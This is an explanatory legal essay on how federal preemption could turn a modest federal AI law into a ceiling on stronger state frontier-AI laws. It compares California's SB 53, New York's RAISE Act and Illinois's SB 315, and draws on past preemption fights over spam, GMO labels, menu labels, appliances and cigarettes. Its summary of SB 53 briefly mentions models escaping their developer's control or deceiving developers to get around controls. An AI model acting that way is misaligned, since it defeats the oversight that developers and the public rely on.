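# How federal preemption can turn minimal standards into limits on stronger state rules

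## How federal law displaces state law, and what makes a standard a floor or a ceiling

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can often regulate the same conduct. When their rules conflict, the federal rule prevails, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow it over their own state's laws. Lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption. It affects most large regulated industries, including drugs, banking, air travel, cars and tobacco, and is now one of the main points of dispute over how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI).

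Congress decides how much state law a federal law displaces. It can set a national minimum and let states require more, or it can forbid them to require more, which makes the minimum also the most that any state can require. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the catastrophic risks of the most capable AI models, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would override them. Congress's choice could determine whether states can keep requirements stricter than the federal ones.

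### Express and implied preemption

Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) divide the Supreme Court's preemption cases into two kinds in *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, courts infer the displacement from the statute's structure and purpose. In both, judges try to determine what Congress intended, mainly from the statute's text.

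Field preemption, one form of implied preemption, arises where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law, or where the federal interest is dominant. The classic case is *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), which concerned grain warehouses. Congress had amended the federal Warehouse Act to make the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over federally licensed warehouses "exclusive". The Court held that state claims about unfair pricing, unsafe elevators and the mixing of different grades of grain were preempted, even if the federal standards were less strict than the state ones. Claims on matters the Act did not address, such as a failure to get state approval for construction contracts, survived.

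When Congress has occupied a field, even a state rule that copies the federal one is preempted. For that reason, the Court in 2012 struck down an Arizona law that punished immigrants for failing to carry a document that federal law already required them to carry. Because the consequences are so sweeping, the Court is slow to find that Congress has occupied a field, and a long and detailed statute is not enough to prove it. Congress can also limit the field in the statute's text. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Court let California block new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to put the waste. California's reasons were economic, and Congress had expressly left the states free to regulate for purposes other than radiation safety.

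Conflict preemption applies when a state law clashes with a federal one, even if Congress has not occupied the field. In the simplest version, nobody can obey both laws. The Court's example is a federal law that forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that forbids the sale of those with less than 8%. The looser version, obstacle preemption, covers state laws that get in the way of what Congress was trying to do. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Congress had imposed sanctions on Burma, and Massachusetts had gone further by restricting its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Massachusetts argued that its law served the same goals as the federal one. The Court replied that Congress had chosen a particular amount of pressure, and that extra pressure from a state would upset this "calibration of force".

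*Crosby* is relevant to AI bills because it shows that a federal standard can work as an upper limit even when no clause in the statute makes it one. As Adkins and colleagues point out, the Court has also found implied preemption in statutes that had an express preemption clause, so a bill with a narrow clause may displace more state law than the clause names.

### The presumption against preemption

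A presumption in favor of the states also comes from *Rice*, where the Court held that courts should assume federal law leaves alone the states' historic "police powers" (their general power to protect health, safety and welfare) unless displacing them was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". For an express preemption clause, this presumption worked as a tie-breaker. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), a case about pesticide labels, the Court said that if two readings of a clause were equally plausible, it would have a duty to accept the one that disfavored preemption.

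The Court has never applied the presumption against preemption consistently, and in several major cases it did not mention it. In 2000 it refused to apply the presumption to a state's regulation of maritime commerce, because the federal government had long regulated that field. In 2009 it applied the presumption to drug labels, although the federal government had regulated them for more than a century.

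The Court's larger retreat from the presumption against preemption came in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), where it suggested that the presumption does not apply when the statute contains an express preemption clause. Lower courts have split over how broadly to read that suggestion. By May 2023, Adkins and colleagues counted four federal appeals courts (the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits) that had dropped the presumption for express clauses. The Third Circuit had kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated.

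If Congress passed an AI law with an ambiguous preemption clause, a federal court in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, would probably interpret the clause without favoring the state. New York and Illinois are in circuits not counted on either side. A drafter who wants state rules to survive should therefore say so in the statute, since courts may no longer resolve ambiguity in the states' favor.

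### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

The federal law on hazardous waste sets a floor, because it provides that nothing in it prohibits a state from imposing requirements "more stringent" than the federal ones. The Federal Meat Inspection Act instead sets a ceiling by barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced that ceiling and read this wording to displace state rules even where a slaughterhouse could comply with both sets.

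Let *f* be the strictness of the federal standard and *s* the strictness of a state's standard, where 0 means no rule and higher numbers mean stricter rules. Under a floor, the stricter of the two applies in that state, so the strictness in force is max(*f*, *s*). Under a ceiling, it is *f* regardless of *s*. A moratorium, which bans state rules for a period, works like a temporary ceiling if Congress replaces them with a federal rule. If Congress doesn't replace them, the strictness in force is 0.

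Take a federal standard of 4 and three states, one with no rule, one with a rule of 3 and one with a rule of 7:

| State's own rule | No federal law | Federal floor of 4 | Federal ceiling of 4 | Moratorium, no federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3.3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing a ceiling over a floor lowers the standard in force by *s* − *f* where the state is stricter, and changes nothing elsewhere. The states at 0 and 3 have the same standard under either design, but the state at 7 has a standard 3 points lower under a ceiling.

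Both sides of a preemption fight can use these numbers honestly. Supporters of the ceiling will note that it raises the average from 3.3 to 4 compared with no federal law, while opponents will note that it lowers the average from 5 to 4 compared with a floor. The right comparison depends on whether Congress would pass the same standard without the ceiling, which is a political question outside the model.

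The longer a federal ceiling lasts, the more strictness it can take away from state rules. Suppose a state's rule stands at 4 when Congress enacts a ceiling of 4, and the state would have tightened its rule by one point a year after the first year. If Congress leaves its own standard alone, the gap is 0 in the first year, 1 in the second and 2 in the third, so over three years the state loses 3 point-years of strictness. Over ten years it loses 45, which is fifteen times as much in a little over three times as long. Setting the federal standard ahead of the states delays the loss. In the same example, a ceiling of 6 would have no effect for three years. If states would have kept their rules the same or loosened them, a ceiling at their present level would never reduce strictness.

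The model counts only forgone strictness as a "cost", but a stricter rule is not always better, and companies benefit from having a single rule to follow. Laws also differ on many points at once. One state may demand faster reports and another larger fines, and a single score for a whole statute would hide that, so the laws have to be compared duty by duty. The comparison also fails for rules like the avocado laws, where the two standards make opposite demands and neither is stricter.

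### Why Congress cannot simply order states to stop

A 1992 federal statute forbade states to authorize sports gambling. New Jersey wanted to allow it, and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). Seven justices backed the central holding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering*. The Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies, but not give orders to state legislatures, which the Court calls commandeering. The statute's defenders objected that earlier cases had struck down only orders to do something, whereas this was an order to refrain. The Court called the distinction empty. It reasoned in part that voters know whom to hold responsible when Congress regulates directly, but not when a state acts on Congress's orders.

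The defenders also argued that the gambling ban was a preemption clause. The Court replied that a preemption clause must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress, and that the Supremacy Clause is not itself such a power. The clause must also be best read as regulating private parties. The ban failed this second requirement because it only instructed legislatures, without giving anyone a federal right to take bets or forbidding anyone to take them.

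The Court contrasted this with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, under which no state "shall enact or enforce any law" relating to airline rates, routes or services. Although that wording also sounds like an order to the states, the justices read it as giving airlines a right to run their business subject only to federal constraints. A state law on fares conflicts with that right and is preempted.

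*Murphy* is not much of an obstacle to a federal AI law that places duties on developers and bars states from adding to them, because such a law also gives developers a federal right to be free of further duties. A moratorium on state laws that sets no federal rule for developers is less secure. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. It is unclear whether such a ban would have given developers a federal right to build AI free of state regulation or only ordered state legislatures not to regulate.

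The airline case helps the moratorium's defenders because Congress there also wanted less regulation and kept states from undoing that choice. But in 1978 Congress was replacing one federal airline policy with another, and airlines remained under some federal constraints. If Congress has set no policy on frontier AI, a court would have to find the federal right in the ban itself. The 2025 moratorium never became law, so no court had to decide the question. A clause that spells out a right for developers would probably be more likely to survive than one that only restricts states, though the Court cares more about substance than wording. Even a thin federal duty would make the ban easier to defend, so a drafter who mainly wants the ban has a reason to attach a minimal standard to it.

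### What the three state laws require

The state rules at risk are recent and closely resemble one another. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenues exceed $500 million.

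The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

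Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and limit these risks. It has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. Developers must comply with the framework, review it every year, and publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. But SB 53 sets no safety level of its own, so a company can comply with a framework that commits it to very little.

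Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new model, and large developers include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

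The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model in the state if doing so created an "unreasonable" risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Phillips-Robins and Singer 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). That provision would have limited developers' conduct rather than requiring disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, and its amended text follows California's template but keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. The act also provides for rulemaking. It requires large developers to keep current filings with the state on their ownership and business (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

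Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, goes beyond the other two laws by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audits as the one prominent difference among three otherwise very similar statutes. According to Latham & Watkins, SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits and some other duties begin a year later.

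The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties, but does not certify that a model is safe. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

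CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, adds that California and New York leave the use of outside evaluators optional and that New York has no whistleblower protections. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year, from 2028 |
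| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

California and Illinois have also set ceilings on local rules. California's SB 53 displaces city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on frontier developers' catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a broader clause in SB 315 that reserves AI regulation to the state.

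If Congress copied California's SB 53, the first of the three state statutes, word for word and made it a ceiling, the federal law would weaken the two that followed. California's rules would be no less strict on the day of signing, but the deadline for incident reports in New York and Illinois would lengthen from 72 hours to 15 days. New York would also lose its ownership filings, and if Congress acted before 2028, Illinois would lose its audits before they started.

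Those losses would also reach people in other states, because a framework published to satisfy California is public everywhere, and so is an Illinois audit summary. Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. A state with no AI law may already get much of the benefit of the strictest one, so the table of three imaginary states understates what a ceiling could take away.

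Some evidence, though not strong, suggests that the states would have kept tightening their rules. Within ten months of SB 53, the reporting deadline had become shorter in two states and audits had become compulsory in one. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that smaller developers might one day need further legislation, and the Illinois bill requires yearly reports, from 2029, that recommend any needed updates. However, New York dropped the strictest part of its bill, and California added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals have failed and the modest ones have passed. It seems reasonable to expect states to tighten their rules slowly, in small steps, and even then a long-lasting federal ceiling would block significant state protections.

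### The question and the checks

All of this leads to one question about any modest federal AI transparency law that carries a preemption clause: would it replace the state rules on frontier risk, or sit beneath them? The title of the bill will not settle it, and neither will its sponsors' description. A reader with the text in hand can work through these checks:

1. Compare the federal duties with the state duties they would replace, one at a time.
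2. Read the preemption clause closely for which state laws it reaches.
3. Find out whether it also ends lawsuits for damages, as the clause in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) did for many claims over medical devices.
4. See whether states may enforce the federal standard with remedies of their own.
5. Look for conflicts from which a court might infer more preemption than the clause states.
6. Ask whether a president or a federal agency could displace state law without Congress.
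7. Ask whether the state rules would survive other constitutional challenges if there were no preemption at all.
8. Find the date on which the bar ends, and work out how likely it is to end then.
9. Weigh what companies and the public gain from one national rule against what they lose when states cannot go further.

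## Comparing the federal rule with the state rules it replaces: spam, modified food and menu labels

The first check compares the federal and state duties by who must comply, what they must do, who can enforce the rule, and when it starts. People tend to neglect the start date. The comparison should include state laws that a governor has signed but that haven't taken effect, as well as any gap between the end of the state rule and the start of the federal one. Since 2003 Congress has overridden state rules on junk email, genetically engineered food and restaurant menus, and in all three cases the dates changed the result.

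### Spam: a state law that never started

California had regulated unsolicited commercial email, or spam, since 1998. Senders had to give a toll-free number or return address for people to stop the messages, and had to mark each one "ADV:", according to FindLaw's *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*. Under this opt-out rule, a company could email anyone until told to stop. In September 2003 the state replaced it with SB 186, an opt-in rule. From January 1, 2004, senders would need a person's "direct consent" or an existing business relationship. The Assembly voted 71 to 7 for the bill, according to Plural Policy's *SB 186* (2003).

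Marketers had coped with the older law by labeling their messages, but labeling would not satisfy SB 186's consent requirement. Law Journal Newsletters' *Spam Gets Canned* (2003) describes how they lobbied Congress to preempt at least the most disruptive parts of SB 186 before it could take effect in January. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Unsolicited Commercial E-Mail* gives the Act's effective date as January 1, 2004, the day SB 186 was to begin.

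| | California SB 186 | CAN-SPAM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Senders of commercial email to or from California | Senders of commercial email nationwide |
| What they must do | Get consent first, unless they already do business with the recipient | Stop once the recipient opts out |
| Who can sue | Recipients, internet providers and the state attorney general | Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers |
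| Start date | January 1, 2004 | January 1, 2004 |

The federal law was weaker on the main duty and on enforcement. ClickZ's *Calif. Enacts Tough Anti-Spam Law* reported that SB 186 would have let an ordinary recipient seek $1,000 per email. Under CAN-SPAM, the only private parties who can sue are internet providers. But the federal law covered more people. Dorsey's *New Federal Anti-Spam Law* (2004) counted more than 35 states that already had spam laws, so the federal law gave people in the remaining states their first.

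In December 2003, the California spam law in force and Congress's rule were both opt-out, so comparing only those two would have missed most of what preemption removed. Illinois's AI audits are also easy to miss in a comparison of laws in force, because they don't begin until 2028.

Congress left the states some power over spam. The preemption clause in the U.S. Code displaces state laws written specifically for commercial email, except any part that "prohibits falsity or deception". It also leaves in place laws that aren't specific to email, such as trespass and contract law, and laws on fraud and computer crime. A state can therefore punish a forged sender's address or a misleading subject line, but not an honest unsolicited advertisement. SB 186's consent rule was meant to cover unsolicited advertisements whether or not they were deceptive.

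Courts then spent years deciding how false a message must be before a state can punish it. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), a federal appeals court held that Oklahoma could not penalize immaterial errors in an email's header, because that would undo the national standard. Three years later, in a case that Orrick (2009) summarized, email advertisers facing claims under a surviving California statute argued that the exception covered only fraud. The judge let the claims over forged headers and misleading subject lines go ahead without proof of every element of fraud. A California appeals court took the same view in 2011.

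Appelman (2004), in *New Federal Anti-Spam Law Sets Nationwide Standards for Commercial Email Messages*, called CAN-SPAM "a toothless tiger" that nullified most of every state's spam law. That may overstate what California lost. SB 186 never went into operation, it faced a likely court challenge, and spammers who forge their addresses will ignore a consent rule as readily as an opt-out rule. The clearest loss was protection from mail sent by legitimate companies, which lobbied against SB 186 but would probably have obeyed it.

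### Genetically engineered food: a label lost for more than five years

Vermont was the first state whose labeling law for genetically engineered food took effect. Daloz (2015), of the state attorney general's office, told Congress that the legislature heard more than a hundred witnesses over two years before enacting Act 120 in May 2014. The law required manufacturers and retailers to disclose on a label or sign that a food was produced with genetic engineering. *District court largely upholds mandatory GE disclosures* (Tushnet, 2015) notes that it also barred manufacturers from calling such food "natural" and exempted restaurants and alcoholic drinks. Food companies sued, but a federal judge declined to block the law.

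Vermont's Act 120 took effect on July 1, 2016. On July 29, President Barack Obama signed a federal law that required disclosure of "bioengineered" food and preempted the state's law. Vermont stopped enforcing Act 120 on August 2, according to the Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2020).

The federal duty was easier to satisfy than Vermont's. Companies could choose between text on the package, a symbol, and a link to a website, such as a scannable code, as World Grain's *U.S. President signs GMO labeling bill into law* explains. Shoppers need a phone and a signal to use a code, while Vermont would have required the information in words on the package. When the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) wrote the detailed federal rule, it also excluded highly refined foods, such as some sugars and oils, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. Vermont's rule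 had depended on how the food was produced, regardless of whether tests could detect such material.

The federal and state rules differed even more in their dates. The federal ban on state rules took effect when the law was signed in 2016. GMWatch's *Parties in Vermont GMO labelling lawsuit agree to dismissal* quotes court papers saying that states could not continue "any requirement relating to the labeling" of whether food is genetically engineered. Congress gave USDA two years to write the federal rule, and USDA published it in December 2018. Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025) dates mandatory compliance from January 1, 2022. For almost five and a half years after the signing, Vermont could not require a label and the federal government did not yet require one.

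By then the scannable codes faced legal problems. USDA's own study had found digital links inadequate, and the department responded by adding an option to request the information by text message, according to Agri-Pulse's *USDA's decade-long struggle on GMO labeling lands in Trump administration's lap*. Retailers and consumer groups sued in 2020. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA's Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule* reports that the trial court found the text-message option deficient but left it in place while USDA reconsidered.

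The federal appeals court went further on October 31, 2025, in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*. It ordered the trial court to end the code and text-message options from a future date, and it rejected the exclusion of highly refined foods. But as Patel and Luo explain in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, the court let USDA keep requiring the word "bioengineered", although the challengers wanted terms that shoppers know better.

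In June 2026 the challengers asked for the two options to end on January 1, 2028, while the government wanted another year, according to the law firm Wiley's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline*. Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* reports that the court chose the earlier date. If that date holds, companies will have to put text or a symbol on the package eleven and a half years after Vermont first required text there.

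Some companies had already changed their packaging because of Vermont's law. Gary Hirshberg, chair of the campaign group Just Label It, told World Grain in 2016 that the disclosures were already appearing on many familiar foods across the country. Joseph Balagtas, an agricultural economist, told Agri-Pulse that the subject is "not a big concern" for consumers. On this evidence, I would not call the practical harm to shoppers large, but the case shows that a federal duty does not always begin when a state duty ends.

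### Menu labels: what states could do between 2010 and 2018

New York City began requiring calorie counts on chain restaurants' menus in 2008, and several states and cities followed with differing rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Nutrition Labeling of Restaurant Menus* (2012) reports that the city covered chains with at least 15 locations nationally and required only calories, while California covered chains with at least 20 locations in the state and also required figures for fat, carbohydrates and sodium. Restaurant companies wanted a single standard, and Congress set one in section 4205 of the Affordable Care Act, signed on March 23, 2010.

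The federal law covered chains with 20 or more locations and barred state and local nutrition labeling requirements for them that were "not identical" to the federal one. California could no longer require these chains to list extra nutrients on the menu, which federal law makes available only on request. But the federal rule eventually covered grocery stores and cinemas that New York's rule had left out, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected it to apply to about 298,600 establishments.

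Restaurants did not have to comply until May 7, 2018, eight years and six weeks after the signing. FDA finished its rule in December 2014 and set a deadline of December 2015, then delayed it by a year. Congress barred spending on enforcement until a year after FDA published guidance, which pushed the deadline to May 2017. The day before that deadline, FDA postponed it again.

In August 2010, FDA said that federal law immediately preempted differing state rules. It said the main federal duties also took effect immediately, but that it would give restaurants time before enforcing them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Answers Questions on When and How to Comply* (2010) reports that, amid confusion about timing, Massachusetts and Davidson County, Tennessee, repealed their menu laws, while Philadelphia kept enforcing its own.

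The 2014 rule gave states and cities a clearer account of what they could still do. FDA (2014) read "identical" to mean identical in effect, so that a city could use its own wording. The agency also rejected a broader reading of the preemption clause, under which some establishments would have escaped federal and local labeling alike, because it saw no sign that Congress had wanted such a gap. The position during the interval was roughly this:

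| State or local rule | Position before May 2018 |
|---|---|
| Calorie rule for chains of 20 or more that differs from the federal one | Preempted, unless FDA grants an exemption |
| Identical calorie rule for those chains | Disputed, and no court decided |
| Calorie rule for smaller chains | Allowed, unless the chain opts into the federal system |
| Warning about food safety | Allowed |

The exception for food-safety warnings had some practical use. In 2015 New York City ordered chain restaurants to put a saltshaker symbol beside very salty dishes, and *Legal Regulation of Sodium Consumption to Reduce Chronic Conditions* notes that FDA's rules did not preempt warnings on menus. FDA also listed ways for states to help enforce the federal standard, but a state could hardly enforce a duty that FDA had postponed.

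The dispute over identical rules led restaurant and grocery associations to sue New York City in 2017. The city had rewritten its calorie rule in 2015 to match FDA's, and had put off enforcement to match FDA's timetable. After the last postponement, it stopped waiting and announced that it would start issuing violations on August 21. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York supported the associations in its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2017). It argued that the compliance date was part of the requirement, so a city that demanded the same calorie counts nine months earlier was imposing something "not identical".

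Public Citizen, a consumer group, replied that Congress had expressly allowed identical local rules and wanted cities to have a continuing role. In *How Menu Labeling Could Lead To A Preemption Dilemma*, Hibbert and Lewis (2017) used the term "passive federal preemption" for the general problem of whether an agency can keep states out of a subject while imposing no duties of its own, perhaps indefinitely. No judge ruled on that question. On August 25 the city agreed not to enforce the rule against the associations' larger members until May 2018, but Havens notes in *What Happens When FDA Delays a Rule?* that the city could still act against chains with 15 to 19 locations.

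The government fairly pointed out that Congress had ordered one of the delays. But its reading of the clause lets an agency suspend a local rule identical to the federal standard by postponing its own deadline. The text doesn't make clear whether Congress intended this, though a drafter could clarify it in one sentence.

Some chains posted calorie counts during the eight years before the federal rule took effect. The New York City Health Department's *Statement from Health Commissioner Dr. Mary T. Bassett* (2017) says that chains in the city had been posting them for nearly ten years. Audits cited in *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants* found that many chains elsewhere had labels by the 2017 deadline. The benefit of the labels is also uncertain, since the Congressional Research Service's *Nutrition Labeling of Restaurant Menu and Vending Machine Items* found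 mixed evidence on whether people order fewer calories when they see them.

### What a delay costs, even when the federal rule is stronger

A gap between preemption and the start of the federal standard can leave a state worse off for years, even if the federal standard is stricter. Using the strictness scores from the earlier model, suppose a state's rule stands at 4 and Congress preempts it immediately, but the federal ceiling of 6 doesn't take effect for two years. Until then the standard in force is 0, so the state loses 4 points a year, or 8 point-years. After that it gains 2 points a year and needs four more years to make up the loss. With an eight-year delay, the state would lose 32 point-years and would not make them up until 24 years after the signing.

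A federal AI law could produce the same gap if it overrode California's SB 53 as soon as it was signed but left an agency to write the reporting rules. Until those rules took effect, developers might not have to report incidents to anyone. A reader can check for this gap by comparing the day the bill ends state duties with the day someone can first enforce the federal ones. The agency's deadline for writing its rule can't stand in for that second date, as USDA and FDA both showed.

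### Appliance efficiency: a ceiling that regulators could not lower

Preemption doesn't have to work this way. California began setting energy standards for refrigerators and air conditioners in the 1970s. Other states followed, and manufacturers asked Congress for a single national set. The National Appliance Energy Conservation Act of 1987 established one, with a preemption clause about as broad as those for food. States seeking a waiver from the Department of Energy had to show unusual and compelling local energy needs.

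Congress handled the start date differently. It wrote the first efficiency levels into the statute, so manufacturers did not have to wait for an agency to set them. State standards in place by early January 1987 could generally stay in force until the federal standard for that product began, so buyers in California did not lose existing protections years before the federal replacements arrived. States lost their power to add new standards before the federal standards began.

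The 1987 law also told the department to review its standards on a schedule, and in 2007 Congress added a general requirement to review each one at least every six years. The department could tighten a standard or leave it alone, but not weaken it. In January 2001 it raised the minimum efficiency of central air conditioners by 30%, and the next administration cut the increase to 20%. Several states and environmental groups sued, and in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004) a federal appeals court enforced the rule against weakening standards and restored the 30% increase.

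The duty to review appliance standards worked much less well. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Energy had missed all 34 deadlines the GAO examined, some by many years. The GAO cited an estimate that delays on four kinds of appliance would cost at least $28 billion in lost energy savings by 2030. States had already sued for a binding timetable and got one in 2006. A review clause is much more effective if someone outside the agency can sue to enforce it.

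The other three laws had nothing comparable. Congress asked for a report on how well CAN-SPAM was working, but did not require anyone to tighten the opt-out rule afterwards. USDA had to study whether shoppers could use digital links. That duty eventually helped the challengers in court, but it concerned access to the information and did not commit the department to strengthening disclosure over time. FDA could keep postponing menu labels while differing state rules stayed preempted.

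Part of the explanation is that efficiency is easy to measure. A refrigerator uses a certain number of kilowatt-hours a year, so a court can tell whether a new standard is weaker than the old one. Congress could protect some AI duties in the same way, such as limits on how many hours a developer has to report an incident or the number of audits it must undergo each year. Frontier AI frameworks would be harder to protect this way, because judges have no agreed scale for deciding whether one framework demands less than another.

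## Reading the preemption clause: what cigarette labeling law shows

After comparing the duties, a reader can use the preemption clause to work out which state laws it displaces. Cigarette law is a good example because Congress has changed its preemption clause twice since 1965, and each change altered what states could do.

### From "statement" to "requirement or prohibition"

In 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General reported that smoking was harmful enough to call for government action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then adopted a rule that would require every cigarette pack and advertisement, from January 1, 1965, to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Several states were also taking action. In recounting this history in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme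 Court cited a 1965 New York statute.

Congress asked the FTC to postpone its rule, and in July 1965 it passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. From 1966, packs had to carry the milder warning "Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", which did not mention cancer or death. The act required no warning in advertisements. Its preemption clause stopped federal agencies and states from requiring any other "statement relating to smoking and health" on the pack, or any such statement in advertisements. The advertising provision was set to expire on July 1, 1969.

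According to the Congressional Research Service, the FTC again proposed a warning in advertisements as that date approached. The Federal Communications Commission was considering a ban on cigarette commercials, and California's senate voted to ban cigarette advertising in print and electronic media. Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969. The act changed "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous" on the warning label, banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, and let the FTC act on print advertising after mid-1971. The FTC required warnings in print advertisements in 1972.

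The 1965 clause barred states from dictating a warning, and the 1969 clause was much wider. States could no longer impose any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the "advertising or promotion" of cigarettes that carried the federal label, so they could hardly regulate cigarette advertising for health reasons.

The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills also changed the Senate's phrase "State statute or regulation" to "State law", which can include rules made by judges. More than twenty years later, four justices relied partly on that change in concluding that the clause applied to some lawsuits for damages.

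### *Cipollone*, claim by claim

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942. In 1983, she and her husband sued three cigarette makers in New Jersey. She died of lung cancer the next year, and their son later took over the case. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett, one of the companies, had broken promises in its advertising before 1966. The jury also found that Liggett had failed to warn her in those years, but her estate received nothing because the jury put 80% of the responsibility on her. The lower courts had refused to consider claims based on later advertising, ruling that federal law preempted them.

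Seven justices agreed that the 1965 clause did not preempt damages suits. They read it as barring legislatures and agencies from ordering companies to print particular warnings, which a jury does not normally do when it awards damages.

The justices split three ways on the 1969 clause. Three would have saved every claim and two would have ended every claim. The four in the middle, led by Justice John Paul Stevens, determined the outcome. They reasoned that an award of damages enforces a legal duty and can therefore be a "requirement or prohibition". They then compared the duty behind each claim with each phrase of the clause:

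| Claim about conduct after the 1969 Act | Result | Deciding phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings | Preempted | Every phrase applied |
| Companies were careless in testing and research | Survived | Not about "advertising or promotion" |
| Companies broke their own promises about safety | Survived | Not "imposed under State law" |
| Advertising undercut the federal warning | Preempted | A "prohibition" counts as well as a "requirement" |
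| Advertising contained false statements | Survived | Not "based on smoking and health" |
| Companies hid facts they had to disclose by other channels | Survived | Not about "advertising or promotion" |
| Companies conspired to deceive the public | Survived | Not "based on smoking and health" |

The claim about broken promises survived because a company chooses its own promises. If a manufacturer offered to pay the medical bills of any customer who developed emphysema, a state that held it to the offer would be enforcing the manufacturer's commitment, not a state requirement. The claim that glamorous advertising neutralized the warning failed because forbidding companies to play down a danger is close to requiring them to mention it.

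The ruling on hidden facts is useful for anyone drafting a transparency law. Stevens said, for example, that the clause would not preempt a state duty to disclose facts about smoking to an administrative agency. A federal ceiling on what companies must tell the public therefore doesn't automatically cover what they must tell a regulator.

This reasoning is weak because it depends on how generally a duty is described. Justice Harry Blackmun argued that if fraud claims rest on a general duty not to deceive, failure-to-warn claims rest on an equally general duty to tell consumers about known risks. Justice Antonin Scalia argued the opposite, that if failure to warn is "based on smoking and health", so is lying about smoking. Stevens conceded that both positions had "some conceptual attraction" but defended his own as the fairest reading of what Congress wanted. He also relied on the presumption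 against preemption, which courts now apply less often to express clauses. Drafters who want fraud suits to survive would do better to exempt them explicitly.

### Billboards and "light" cigarettes

In January 1999 the attorney general of Massachusetts banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. He argued that the cigarette clause did not apply because he was protecting children, and because he was regulating where an advertisement could appear, not what it said. The federal government supported him.

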